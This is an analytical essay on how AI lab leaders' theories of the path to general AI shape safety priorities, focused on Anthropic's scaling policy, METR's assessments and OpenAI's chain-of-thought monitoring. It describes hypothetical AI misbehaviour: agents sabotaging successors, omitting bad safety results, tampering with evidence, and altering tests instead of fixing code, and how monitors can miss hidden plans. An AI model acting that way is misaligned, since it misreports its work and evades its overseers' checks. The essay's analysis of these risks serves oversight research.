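# How AI lab leaders' theories of the path to general AI shape their safety priorities

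## The theories, and how to test whether they shape safety work

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do most or all of the thinking work that people can. Several companies are trying to build it, and their leaders disagree publicly about how close it is and what is still missing. Kahn (2026), in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*, reported the range of views at the World Economic Forum that January. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, expected AI to do Nobel-level research in several fields within two years. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought one or two more breakthroughs might be needed first. Yann LeCun, who had left Meta to found AMI Labs, held that language models would never reach AGI. Some of the disagreement is about definitions, since Hassabis reserves the term AGI for a system with every human cognitive ability,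 including the creativity of great scientists and artists.

A path theory, as used here, is a leader's stated view of what will turn present systems into general AI. These theories guide how labs spend money on making models more capable. It is less obvious whether they also guide safety work, meaning which dangers a lab prepares for.

### How developers make a language model

Each theory of the path to general AI is partly a view of how AI models are developed today. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the stages. In pretraining, developers feed a network of artificial neurons billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months. For a language model, these are mostly text. Whenever the network makes a mistake, the training software adjusts its weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections between neurons. Developers then refine the model with reinforcement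 learning, a trial-and-error process that makes rewarded behaviour more likely. A person may mark the better of two answers, or a program may check whether a piece of code works. Once the model is released, its weights stay fixed. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) gives the order as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. The company may later retrain the model and release a new version, but conversations with users don't change the weights.

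### Five ideas about what is missing

Scaling means improving models by adding computing power, data and training without changing the basic method. OpenAI's GPT-2 had 1.5 billion adjustable numbers, while its successor, GPT-3, had 175 billion and learned from far more text. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* (2026), an article in the AI publication Transformer, uses the two models to show how much scaling can improve performance. A leader who believes in scaling thinks it will be enough, or nearly enough, to reach general AI.

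Recursive self-improvement is the idea that AI systems will design and build their own successors, with people contributing less each round. For example, a model might propose a change to the training code, run the experiment overnight and keep the change if it helps. The next model, trained with the improved code, then does the same job faster. Supporters of this idea usually support scaling too, because they expect the AI researcher to be a scaled-up language model.

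A world model is a learned model that predicts how a situation will change, including in response to an action. According to Transformer, a robot used Meta's world model, V-JEPA 2, to move particular objects on command without having seen them before. LeCun thinks pretraining on text cannot teach a system to connect cause and effect. The evidence is mixed. Researchers who trained a small language model only on lists of moves in the board game Othello found a representation of the board in its internal activity. Others trained models to give almost flawless driving directions in New York, but found an internal map full of nonsensical routes.

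In continual learning, a model keeps learning after release, so its weights change with use instead of staying frozen. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative gives the example of an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot, whose weights change whenever a programmer accepts, rejects or corrects a suggestion. After six months, CodeBot is no longer the model that the evaluators tested. Most released models do not learn this way, as Wilf-Townsend (2025) points out in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*. A chatbot that remembers a user's name is reading it from stored notes. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, use the term more broadly to include what a model picks up within one conversation and what it writes to a store for later. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (2026), explains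 why notes may not be enough. If a line of students each tried the saxophone once and left written advice for the next, no student would play well at the first attempt, however good the advice.

Embodiment is the view that general intelligence needs, or will come through, acting in the physical world. Driving is the usual example. A writer for Transformer had to log 50 hours of supervised driving to become eligible for a licence in Florida, and reading about cars could not have replaced that practice.

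Few leaders hold only one of these views. LeCun combines world models with learning from the consequences of action. Hassabis thinks there is a roughly 50% chance that one or two big ideas are still missing, which leaves a good chance that scaling alone is enough. Progress on one approach could also lead to progress on another. For example, a scaled-up model might work out how to make continual learning possible, in which case the disagreement between supporters and critics of scaling would turn out to have been partly about timing.

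### Safety frameworks and capability thresholds

A safety framework is a lab's published rules for testing models for severe risks and for what the lab does when a model meets a test's criteria. Most frameworks are based on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the lab has to strengthen its safeguards.

A hypothetical lab worries about break-ins to computer networks. Before each release, its staff have the new model try to break into a replica of a well-defended company network. If the model gets in without human help, it has reached the threshold. The lab may then offer it only to security firms it has vetted, and must move the model's weights to storage that far fewer employees can access. The lab delays the release until those measures are ready.

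Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023 was the first such document. It matched levels of capability with safeguards and committed the company to pause if it could not put the safeguards in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026). METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reports that twelve companies had published such policies by December 2025, and that nine of the policies contained capability thresholds. The dangers that METR, which itself tests AI models for dangerous abilities, found most often in them were help with biological weapons or cyberattacks and AI that automates AI research. Help with weapons or cyberattacks is a form of misuse, in which people use a model to do harm. Some policies also address misalignment, in which a model pursues aims that its developers did not intend.

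### What each theory should lead a lab to do

A theory of how to reach general AI matters for safety because different routes would produce machines that go wrong in different ways. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind scientist, made this argument to Transformer. A language model picks up something close to ordinary human values from the vast amount of human writing it learns from, which gives developers a tolerable starting point. A system that learns only from its own trial and error lacks that starting point. In one early OpenAI experiment, software steering a boat in a racing game circled to collect points instead of heading for the finish. Theories can also affect budgets, because a leader who thinks robots are unimportant to reaching general AI has little reason to fund research on the injuries they cause.

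If the theories do carry over into safety work, the pattern should look like this:

| Path theory | Likely to prepare for | Likely to neglect |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling, with AI doing AI research | Misuse; theft of model weights; runaway acceleration of AI progress; misaligned agents working inside the lab | Learning after release; robots |
| World models | Badly stated objectives; errors of prediction | Misuse through text |
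| Continual learning | Values that drift after release | One-off tests before release, and rules that rest on them |
| Embodiment | Physical injury | Misuse of knowledge, such as advice on making weapons |

A lab leader who believes in scaling will see the next model as the most dangerous one because of what it will know and be able to do. Strangers could use it to plan an attack, and a thief could copy a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. The next model might also automate AI research. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) treats automated research as a risk that has no single route to harm but could worsen other risks, including the concentration of power and the loss of control to AI systems. The paper would set the threshold for automated research by the observed pace of AI progress, whereas for misuse it estimates expected harm.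 The agents doing the research would also work inside the lab, close to its code, where a misaligned one could interfere with its successors. Getting models to learn after release seems less pressing on this view, since automated researchers may solve that problem. Marblestone raises this possibility, though he does not expect it soon.

World models shift attention to planning. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot approaching an obstacle that it can no longer see. If the robot's internal state no longer includes the obstacle, the model predicts a clear path, the planner picks it, and the robot may not have time to stop. A planner also tends to land on such errors, because it searches for the action with the best predicted result, and that prediction may be the most mistaken one.

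*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives this a precise form. Let π and π′ be two policies, that is, two rules for choosing actions. Let J(π) be the total reward that π earns on average in the real world, with later rewards counting for less, and let Ĵ(π) be the total that the learned model predicts. The model is exploitable if, for some pair of policies,

J(π) > J(π′) but Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π).

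The planner ranks the worse policy above the better one. The paper proves that such a pair of policies essentially always exists when the range of available policies is wide enough, unless the model ranks all policies exactly as the real world does or ranks them all equally. There is a weaker guarantee for plans that look only a limited distance ahead. A lab that relies on world models therefore has a strong reason to study prediction errors and how far ahead its systems plan.

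Accurate prediction would not be enough for safety, because the planner's choices also depend on its objective. A delivery robot that correctly predicts it will knock over a bicycle will go ahead if its objective counts only delivery time. Wang and colleagues distinguish failures of prediction from failures of the objective. They add that some world models predict only what affects the task, so a hazard that the objective omits may be missing from the forecast too. Misuse through text is barely a concern under this theory, at least for a leader who expects text models to lose their importance.

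Continual learning can make safety tests less reliable. In the CodeBot example, users often object when the assistant refuses a request, and most of those who object have a legitimate purpose. An assistant that learns from satisfied users will gradually refuse less, even if no one attacks it. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* (2026) compares this with people who bill by the hour and can become less honest about their time as they learn on the job. Training can also have side effects that are hard to foresee. Pacchiardi and colleagues mention a model that talked more about goblins after it was rewarded for a nerdy manner. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025) notes that many testing and alignment methods assume a single model that does not change. A leader who expects continual learning should therefore put little faith in a single examination before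 release, and might prefer the monthly or quarterly inspections that Patel suggests.

If general AI requires a body, the main concern becomes physical harm. In *Embodied AI*, Perlo, Robey and Barez (2025) list physical, informational, economic and social risks from AI that acts in the physical world, and judge that existing rules for industrial robots and autonomous vehicles do not cover them all. Their list includes deliberate physical harm and mass surveillance, so robot makers still have to consider misuse. Misuse of knowledge, such as using a chatbot to learn how to culture a pathogen, is a more remote concern under this theory.

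### What would count for and against the link

A lab's safety work can match its row without having been shaped by its leader's theory. Weapons, cyberattacks and automated research are the most common concerns across the twelve policies METR reviewed, and a lab could copy them from other labs without holding any theory. Any lab also has reason to watch for drift in its models' behaviour. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) notes that further training on harmless data can weaken a model's safety behaviour, and *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) notes that providers already update models under unchanged names. Better evidence is work that distinguishes a lab from others and that its leader's theory identifies as a priority, together with an omission that the theory explains, provided the lab had the staff and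 opportunity to do the missing work.

A lab's products can also explain its safety priorities. A company that sells robots will worry about robots hurting people, whatever its founder thinks about the path to general AI. The informative cases are those in which a lab's product doesn't fit its leader's theory, as when a lab sells a chatbot but its chief scientist thinks chatbots won't lead to general AI.

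If labs with different theories had the same safety priorities, that would be strong evidence against the claim that theories shape priorities, because the theories would be making no visible difference. Labs with the same theory but different priorities would be weaker evidence against it, since a theory might limit the options a lab considers while something else, such as law or money, decides among them. The most informative case would be a lab whose priorities change while its leader's theory stays the same, because the comparison holds the lab and its leader constant.

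That last comparison requires care with dates. GovAI dates the third major version of Anthropic's policy to 24 February 2026, and Anthropic (2026) records further changes on 2 and 29 April. Removing a whole category of risk affects which risks come first, but many such revisions concern procedure. The 29 April revision, for example, gave the trust that oversees the company the power to approve its choice of outside reviewers.

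Predictions about leaders who combine theories can also be untestable. Together, the rows of the table cover almost every danger, so no finding could count against a prediction based on all of them. The prediction for a mixed theory therefore has to come from the part that the leader stresses most, and it has to be recorded before anyone looks at the lab's safety work.

### What frameworks, job advertisements and papers can show

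A framework shows which dangers a company was willing to name in public on a given date and what it promised to do about them, but not whether it kept the promise. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites a study of earlier voluntary commitments in which companies did best on marking AI-made content and worst on protecting model weights. Eleven of METR's twelve policies promise to protect weights, so written promises are weak evidence on weight theft, one of the main predictions for a scaling lab.

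What a framework leaves out is also ambiguous evidence of a lab's priorities. Anthropic's February 2026 version dropped cyberattacks as a category, but the company kept testing for them, according to Anterola and colleagues. They also warn that thresholds are hard to compare. OpenAI's cyber threshold depends on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on how much extra harm to expect, so a model could cross OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's.

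Job advertisements give an earlier view of where a lab plans to spend money, often in more detail than a framework does. An opening for someone to study how AI agents misbehave inside the company suggests that somebody has approved a salary for that work. The advertisement doesn't show whether the lab filled the post, whether managers listen to the person hired, or how many colleagues that person has. Labs also move existing staff onto safety problems without advertising, and small labs hire generalists.

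Papers come closest to showing what work a lab has done, and outsiders can examine their methods. But a paper may reflect its researchers' curiosity more than the leader's priorities, and labs choose what to publish. *International AI Safety Report 2026* says public knowledge of how companies build, protect and test their most advanced models is limited, especially for systems they use only internally. Misaligned agents inside the lab are among the dangers a scaling lab should care about most, but outsiders can see little of how it handles them.

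There are few labs, and some theories have only one or two prominent champions, so a finding about world-model companies may be little more than a finding about LeCun. Some of the companies that follow a single theory most closely are also very young. At Ineffable Intelligence, the former DeepMind researcher David Silver hopes to reach superintelligence through trial and error. Ineffable and AMI Labs have each raised more than $1 billion, but Ineffable has no product, and AMI Labs raised its money without any plan for revenue. Companies this young have had little occasion to write a safety framework, and their silence about misuse may come from their theories or from their age.

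## Anthropic: scaling, and AI that does AI research

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, prefers the term "powerful AI" to AGI. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* defines it as a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can work alone for days or weeks on a task. It has no body, but it can do whatever a person working remotely could do, including running laboratory equipment and robots through a computer. A company could run millions of copies, each working perhaps ten to a hundred times as fast as a person. Amodei calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

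Amodei doesn't think a big idea is missing. In February 2026 he told Patel that his view had changed little since 2017, when he wrote a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". On this hypothesis, progress depends on a few ingredients, chiefly computing power, the amount and quality of data, the length of training, and a training objective that still works as the other ingredients grow, while clever new methods matter much less. A lab that keeps adding the ingredients should see steady gains, and *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei's January 2026 essay, describes progress so far as a smooth rise.

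The same essay also describes a feedback loop. Claude, Anthropic's model, was already writing much of the company's code, which sped up development of the next Claude. Amodei thought that models able to build their successors without people might be only one or two years away. This theory implies that the lab should give the highest priority to misuse, stolen weights, runaway acceleration and misaligned agents working inside the lab, and the lowest to robots and models that keep learning after release.

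### How much of the research Claude already does

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, gives internal figures on the feedback loop. As of May, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that staff merged into the company's codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

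Anthropic warns that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code and ignores their quality. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used standard economic models to estimate what the figure implies for research, and found a more than twofold gain in a researcher's total output if the new code is as good as the old. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree. In a March poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median estimate was higher, at about four times as much output with the model Mythos Preview as with no AI. The company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because METR has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

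Tests are less subject to wishful thinking. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing every correctness check. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The size of the speed-up depends on how slow the starting code was, so the result doesn't imply that real training runs would go 52 times faster, but the improvement from one model to the next is large.

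In that test somebody else has chosen the goal, which is harder to automate, and Anthropic's evidence on whether models can do it is mixed. The company collected 129 moments at which one of its researchers, working with Claude on an open-ended problem, had chosen a poor next step. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked them to propose a next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the model's proposal was better than the researcher's. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64%. At another 127 moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20% of the time. Claude may therefore help researchers correct poor choices, but these results don't show that it could replace a researcher who is choosing well.

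Anthropic replies that good judgement may matter less than people suppose. Ideas as important as the transformer, the network design behind current language models, come years apart. In between, researchers scale something up, see what breaks and fix it, and Claude is good at that. If people only choose directions, each of them can direct far more work than before. This is a fair description of much machine-learning research, but Anthropic also concedes that more computing power and data might never produce the judgement of a great researcher, in which case a new idea would be necessary. It thinks progress is unlikely to stall for this reason. It expects research to be substantially automated, with people still setting the direction, and considers it plausible that models will build their successors entirely by themselves. Code review is already a bottleneck, because staff cannot review code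 as fast as Claude writes it.

### What scaling means when algorithms do most of the work

In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, released data that complicates the idea of scaling. His *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) charts the pretraining loss of the company's models, which measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. Kaplan wrote that better algorithms have been the main source of growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) also reports, and some of those models advanced the frontier. A reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, suggests that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more.

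Anthropic can combine both kinds of progress in one number, which researchers call effective compute. Suppose a lab triples the computing power it uses for training and also finds methods that need only a third as much power for the same result. Its next model is as good as if the lab had kept its old methods and used nine times the power.

Only the extra computing power in this example is scaling in the ordinary sense. The better methods change the training itself, though mostly by making the same kind of training more efficient. Kaplan's figures are consistent with Amodei's claim that general AI needs no fundamental breakthrough. They fit less well with his view that clever methods matter little, unless he means only methods that would replace the whole approach. Anthropic's theory is now better described as steady improvement of a known approach, with AI able to do a growing share of that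 work.

This matters for safety because better algorithms, unlike data centres, don't take years to build. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, argued that progress could speed up even if training runs barely grew, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Rules that apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would then miss some capable ones. Anthropic called that threshold a starting point when it supported SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes its training is more efficient.

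It also gives a thief more reason to steal methods, which would make all of a rival's later models cheaper to build, whereas stolen weights give the rival only one model.

### The four thresholds

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. It has four capability thresholds. For each one, Anthropic gives its own plans and stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone.

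| Threshold | What would cross it | Anthropic's own plans |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical and biological weapons | A model that significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage | Filters on dangerous conversations, exemptions for trusted users, rewards for finding ways past the filters, security controls |
| New chemical and biological weapons | A model that can stand in for one of the few hundred specialists a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit | At least the same protections across more uses, and advice to policymakers on detection and response |
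| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | A system with wide access, heavy use and some capacity for subterfuge, which could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much likelier | Regular reports on the models' abilities and behaviour, the company's monitoring and the level of risk |
| Automated research | A system that can replace, or dramatically speed up, large teams of top researchers in fields where fast progress is dangerous | Ambitious security research, logs of all critical AI development, alignment tests, reports with outside review |

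Much of this fits the prediction, though weapons thresholds are too common to be strong evidence for it. The threshold for misaligned AI is more distinctive and matches the prediction closely. Anthropic expects it to apply first to systems used heavily inside AI companies, since these could interfere with how their successors learn or with the evidence about whether those successors are safe. For example, an agent running safety tests might leave a bad result out of its summary, leading staff to approve a model they should have held back.

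The automated research threshold follows even more closely from Amodei's theory. A model meets it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at no more than about five times their cost. A model also meets it if the pace of AI progress doubles in a way that plausibly owes much to automated research and seems likely to lead to further acceleration.

### What it takes to double the rate of progress

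Anthropic explains the doubling with an example in which computing power and algorithms each normally contribute a factor of three per year, so effective compute grows 3 × 3 = 9-fold. Twice the rate of progress means two years' progress in one year, so effective compute would have to grow 9 × 9 = 81-fold in that year.

If computing power still grows only threefold because nobody can build data centres any faster, algorithms have to supply the remaining factor of 27. That is three years of the old algorithmic progress in one (3 × 3 × 3). The required speedup is smaller if algorithms accounted for more of the earlier progress. If their share was two-thirds instead of half, two and a half times the old rate would be enough. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gives the same range of two and a half to three times.

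Researchers would have to speed up by more than that. They need computing power to test their ideas as well as time to think of them, and AI helps mainly with their own labour. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its study of Anthropic, uses a simple model in which labour and experiments matter equally:

algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × computing power for experiments).

With computing power fixed, three times the algorithmic progress requires 3² = 9 times the labour. Allowing for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share of it, Cotra estimates four to nine times. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so the gain needed to keep up the faster pace might by now be about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelvefold with the company's internal models. The agreement is interesting but not strong evidence, because both numbers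 are rough and Cotra's depends heavily on the assumption that labour and experiments count equally.

Whether Anthropic's threshold has been met depends on what it measures. In the same model, the fourfold gain from the March poll, if accurate, would double the rate of algorithmic progress but make total progress only about one and a half times as fast. Anthropic clarified on 2 April that the threshold refers to the rate of progress in AI capabilities. Readers had pointed out that the earlier wording could also mean a doubling of researchers' productivity, which the poll, taken at face value, would already have shown. The company said the clarification didn't significantly alter the policy. Its choice is defensible because faster progress would leave society less time to prepare, but AI may have been doing most of the research for months by the time the rate of progress doubles.

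The July revision narrowed the threshold further. If easy ideas ran out and progress without AI would fall to half its old pace, but AI restored that pace, progress would be twice as fast as it would be without AI. Anthropic would not count this as meeting the threshold, because a steady trend does not indicate runaway progress. The company admits that the threshold has been difficult to apply. Even before the February 2026 rewrite, it had found it increasingly hard to rule out that new models met an earlier version, and had relied on more subjective assessments than it wanted.

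### METR's estimate, and Anthropic's

METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 to find out whether progress had really sped up. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on computing power, staffing and unreleased models. METR concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

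The published evidence comes mainly from an index that combines scores on many benchmarks into one scale. Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The result depends on which models analysts include. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that the released models alone could be read as showing a single jump at Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. The recent internal models make that reading hard to defend. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that other analyses of the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that adding other labs' models lowers the estimate to 1.4.

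METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to AI. Outsiders can't properly check that estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove information that could help other developers go faster. That reason is consistent with Kaplan's account of where progress comes from, since a company whose lead rests on its methods has more to lose from describing them. METR also saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop a further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this too.

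Anthropic had been more cautious in public than in private about how much AI was speeding up its research. In August it said publicly that the speedup was not yet "by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the unredacted report put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and thought that "roughly two" would have told readers more. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

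In early November, Anthropic wrote in its share-offering prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra argued that METR's findings showed it had already met it. On 10 November, an amended prospectus stated that the company had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than what it had observed from current ones. The policy allows this, since an expected doubling counts as much as an observed one. Acting on a forecast is also more cautious if acceleration can build on itself. But the wording let Anthropic accept the obligations without conceding that its current models had doubled the pace of progress. The main new obligation is outside review. Whenever a risk report covers a model past this threshold and leaves out information that an outside expert would need, Anthropic must give at least one independent reviewer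 a nearly complete version and let that reviewer publish a verdict.

### Misaligned agents inside the company

As late as October 2025, Anthropic's policy had taken effect mainly against misuse, according to Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. They judged the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models very low but not negligible. In its August 2026 report, the company raised its estimate from very low to low. Amodei's theory had not changed in the meantime, but the models had become more capable and were doing more of the company's work. His theory would therefore predict this shift of attention towards sabotage.

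Outside reviewers have been more impressed by Anthropic's choice of subject than by its arguments. In May, METR (2026) found that the February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The report relied on a small staff survey with loosely worded questions, and it did not account for the possibility that research could speed up substantially before AI fully automated it. In October, METR reviewed the claim that the risk from misalignment was low as of July. Its best guess was that the claim was correct, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do great harm. Amodei's own theory implies that this will soon change. METR gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and evidence left out of the public version led it to think the company's monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside.

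Some of Anthropic's research is clearly tied to that deadline. In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei argued that people need to understand the inner workings of models before a country of geniuses arrives, which he thought could happen as early as 2026 or 2027. Interpretability is the study of a network's internal activity to find out what it is computing. Amodei wanted it to detect most problems in models reliably by 2027. His forecast about the path to general AI sets the timetable for this research, which is closer to direct evidence of influence on safety priorities than anything in the policy. The policy also commits Anthropic to using interpretability in its alignment tests.

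On this theory, AI systems that do research could also work on safety. In an experiment Anthropic published in April 2026, Claude agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, a stand-in for people supervising AI more capable than they are. A score of zero meant the strong model did no better than its weak supervisor, and 100% meant it did as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week, while the agents reached 97% after 800 hours of combined work, with about $18,000 of computing power. However, people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models. Anthropic also acknowledges in its policy that if AI systems do much of the research behind a safety assessment, a deceptive one could tamper with the evidence.

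Anthropic has also tried to show outsiders the pace of automation. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of the company's research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its agents and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams.

In September 2026 Amodei called for the industry to slow down. His first concern was AI's growing part in building its successors. His November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed laws that would include a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. Someone who expected progress to come mainly from bigger data centres would have little reason to propose a pause at that point. Kaplan also supports pacing but has reservations about using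 pretraining loss to set the limits.

### Weapons, energy and robotics

In principle, the automated research threshold covers energy, robotics and weapons development as well as AI. For now, Anthropic tests only for the automation of AI research. It reasons that AI research suits the current strengths of AI systems and is easier to assess than other fields, and that automating it could bring on all the other dangers very quickly.

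The argument from current strengths is sound, though limited, because a model can write and test training code on a computer, while building a new battery or drone requires a workshop. The argument from ease of assessment is weaker, because Anthropic has repeatedly had to redefine the threshold and METR's estimates vary widely. Ease of assessment also has little to do with how dangerous the other fields are.

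The last argument assumes Amodei's theory is right. If AI has to speed up AI research before it can transform other fields, a lab that monitors AI research will have some warning of those changes. But a weapons laboratory could use today's models, with its own data and test ranges, to speed up missile design without accelerating AI progress, and Anthropic's tests would not detect it. The two weapons thresholds wouldn't either, because they cover only chemical and biological weapons. Even if AI research does come first, the warning could be short. In *When AI builds itself*, the company expects robotics to follow recursive self-improvement, perhaps quickly. That gives it a reason to run robotics tests later, but to prepare them in advance.

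Anthropic has done some research with robots. In Project Fetch, published in November 2025, two teams of employees with no background in robotics programmed a robot dog, and the team that could use Claude got further and worked faster. The experiment measured how much a language model helps people control a robot, which is a separate problem from preventing injuries. The policy has no threshold for physical accidents. That omission fits the theory, but a company that doesn't make robots would probably leave accidents out anyway.

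### Cyberattacks, stolen weights and learning after release

It is harder to explain why Anthropic dropped cyberattacks as a category in February, though it still tests for them. Misuse is a central worry in Amodei's theory, and Anthropic's experience supports that worry. Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious software vulnerabilities in the first weeks of Project Glasswing, the company's programme for using the model to secure important systems. Anthropic must have had some reason other than the theory for handling cyberattacks outside the thresholds.

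The evidence on weight theft is mixed. At the automated research threshold, Anthropic recommends that the industry reach roughly the fourth of five security levels defined by the research institute RAND, which is meant to stop most operations by the leading state hacking groups. In its own plan, Anthropic commits to research towards that kind of protection but sets no date for achieving it. In May 2025 it also decided that its existing safeguards didn't have to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing weights. It argued that the main danger from automated research at that stage was sabotage by the AI systems themselves, which doesn't require anyone to steal the weights. Anthropic's theory would lead us to expect concern about both theft and sabotage, and the company has put sabotage first.

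Anthropic's policy has no threshold for learning after release either. Amodei told Patel that the country of geniuses might not need it, though Anthropic was working on it. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months covering all its publicly released models, so a model that changed with use would come up for review again. Between those dates, the policy requires an extra report when the company releases a much more capable model or finds that an internal one poses significantly greater risks. If a public model's values drifted after release, without a new launch, the change could go unreported for months.

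## OpenAI: reasoning models and the automated researcher

OpenAI's leaders share most of Amodei's theory, since they too expect scaling to lead to AI that does AI research. The company's 2018 charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, sets a lower bar for danger. He argues in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that a system can be very useful or very dangerous without matching every human ability, as long as it surpasses enough of them.

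Pachocki attributes progress mainly to growing computing power. He treats new algorithms largely as discoveries researchers make while scaling up, and notes that algorithmic progress tends to go with access to computing power. Algorithms play a bigger role at Anthropic, according to Kaplan's figures, but the two accounts are compatible if finding good algorithms requires large computers.

Reasoning models are especially important in OpenAI's version of the theory. These models write out their working, or chain of thought, before they answer. Given a hard equation, a reasoning model may try one method, find a mistake and start again. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI rewards correct final answers, which strengthens the reasoning habits that produced them. Pachocki writes that a project in mid-2023 first convinced him that this training would scale. Three years later, based on internal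 results, he strongly expects that the same pace of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement.

In October 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, set goals of having an automated research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI announced in September that it had met the first goal. Pachocki calls the automated researcher the company's top priority. He says OpenAI could make its models better at mathematics research specifically, but considers self-improvement and automated alignment work more urgent.

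The theory predicts the same priorities at OpenAI as at Anthropic. It also suggests that a lab that gets much of its progress from written reasoning will care more than other labs about whether people can read that reasoning.

### Why OpenAI bet on reading the reasoning

Pachocki bases his case for monitoring on how little developers can specify in advance. They don't design a neural network part by part, and the results of training sometimes surprise them. A model may behave well on familiar tasks but badly in situations its training didn't cover. Nobody has a satisfactory theory of when this will happen, and Pachocki doubts that anyone will develop one soon without help from more powerful AI. For now, he thinks checking whether alignment methods work is arguably more important than the methods themselves.

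Chain-of-thought monitoring is a way to check a model's behavior by reading the reasoning it writes as it works. Suppose an agent has to repair a program so that it passes a set of tests, and it writes that a proper repair would take too long, so it will alter the tests instead. A monitor, usually another AI model, can read this plan and alert staff. The training software scores only whether the tests pass, so the agent is not penalized for writing the plan down. If OpenAI did penalize it for that, the agent might learn to leave the plan out and still alter the tests.

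The company therefore tries not to train the reasoning itself. When it released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, it hid the raw chain of thought from users. If customers could have read it, OpenAI would have come under pressure to make it polite and presentable. Hiding the reasoning also stopped rivals from training their own models on it, a commercial motive that Pachocki describes as secondary.

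A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning won't find bad habits that need no written reasoning, a limit OpenAI accepted from the start. OpenAI was betting that anything a model could do only by reasoning would show up in that reasoning, so the most complicated schemes would leave the most evidence.

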